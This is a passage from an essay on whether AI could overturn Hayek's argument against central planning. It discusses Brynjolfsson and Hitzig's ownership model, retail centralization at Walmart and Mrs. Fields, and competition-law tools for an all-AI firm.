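Economists had a version of this argument about socialism in the twentieth century. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without private owners there can be no real market prices for machines and factories, and so no way to plan their use well. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices. Friedrich Hayek answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board could never have the information. He argued that much of the knowledge that matters is about a particular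 time and place, such as which lorry is about to drive home half-empty, and that the people who have it often can't pass it on.

AI might weaken Hayek's argument, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. It can turn local knowledge into data that travels, and it can process far more data in one place than any human head office could. They support this with a model in which either a head office or local managers own a company's assets. With two managers, central ownership is certainly better if

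λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more a manager's effort achieves when the head office directs all the assets together, and α is the share of a manager's contribution that she could achieve alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership wins whenever joint direction raises the value of effort by more than 60%. It may win below that too, since the condition is stricter than it has to be.

With *N* managers and a head office that can keep track of only *K* of their assets, the condition becomes

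λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 managers and an α of 0.2, central control is worthwhile only if λ exceeds 2.4 when the head office can follow half of the assets, or 1.2 when it can follow all of them. Better AI raises *K*, so it makes central control worthwhile in more cases.

The result may be even stronger for an all-AI firm. In the model, local ownership is useful because it motivates managers to learn their local business. Copies that shared the firm's goals wouldn't need that incentive, so the main remaining limit would be how much information the centre can process. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect some decisions to stay local even if AIs make them all, because signals take time to travel and no instructions can cover every situation an agent might meet.

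Retail chains used technology to centralize decisions long before today's AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. According to the census studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, the share of American retail sales and employment held by single-shop businesses fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007.

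These cases show that a head office can replace a shop manager's judgment. But Walmart still had competitors, so customers who disliked its prices could go elsewhere, and its suppliers' other customers helped set the prices it paid. Recording what people bought is also easier than knowing what they would have bought from a shop that nobody has opened. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI has more trouble with rare situations and unusual tastes, though they expect these exceptions to shrink. Chatterji and colleagues allow that an AI planner could in theory make firms and markets unnecessary, but note that the best way to divide scarce resources among people who want different things is hard to compute, even for a very advanced system.

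I find Hayek's argument about information less convincing for an all-AI firm than Gwern's argument about feedback. A firm whose agents record everything they see could move much of its local knowledge to the centre. But it would still need someone outside the firm to show it when it was wrong, and a copy of its planner would be a bad choice for that role.

Competition law could keep several firms in business even if a single firm would be cheaper. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention merger control, which lets governments block one company from buying another, and structural separation, which forces a company to split parts of its business. They also mention rules that make companies share data or let customers take their data to a competitor. These rules would be especially useful where exclusive records keep rivals out.

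Merger control seems the part of competition law least suited to limiting Patel's firm. In his essay, mega-Sundar simulates how the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, would respond if Google bought eBay. But a firm that can copy its staff might not need to buy eBay, because it could use the copies to build a competitor, and the Commission would have no merger to block. American and European law restrict how a dominant company may treat its rivals, but they allow a company to become dominant by offering customers something better.

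Structural separation might work better, because governments could apply it to the scarce inputs, for example by stopping a company that owns a leading model from competing with the firms that rent it. The renters would then be free to compete, although the owner could still charge them a great deal. Governments may also want to act for reasons other than prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can turn into concentrated political power, and a firm with more workers than most countries have citizens would probably attract governments' attention well before it absorbed the economy.
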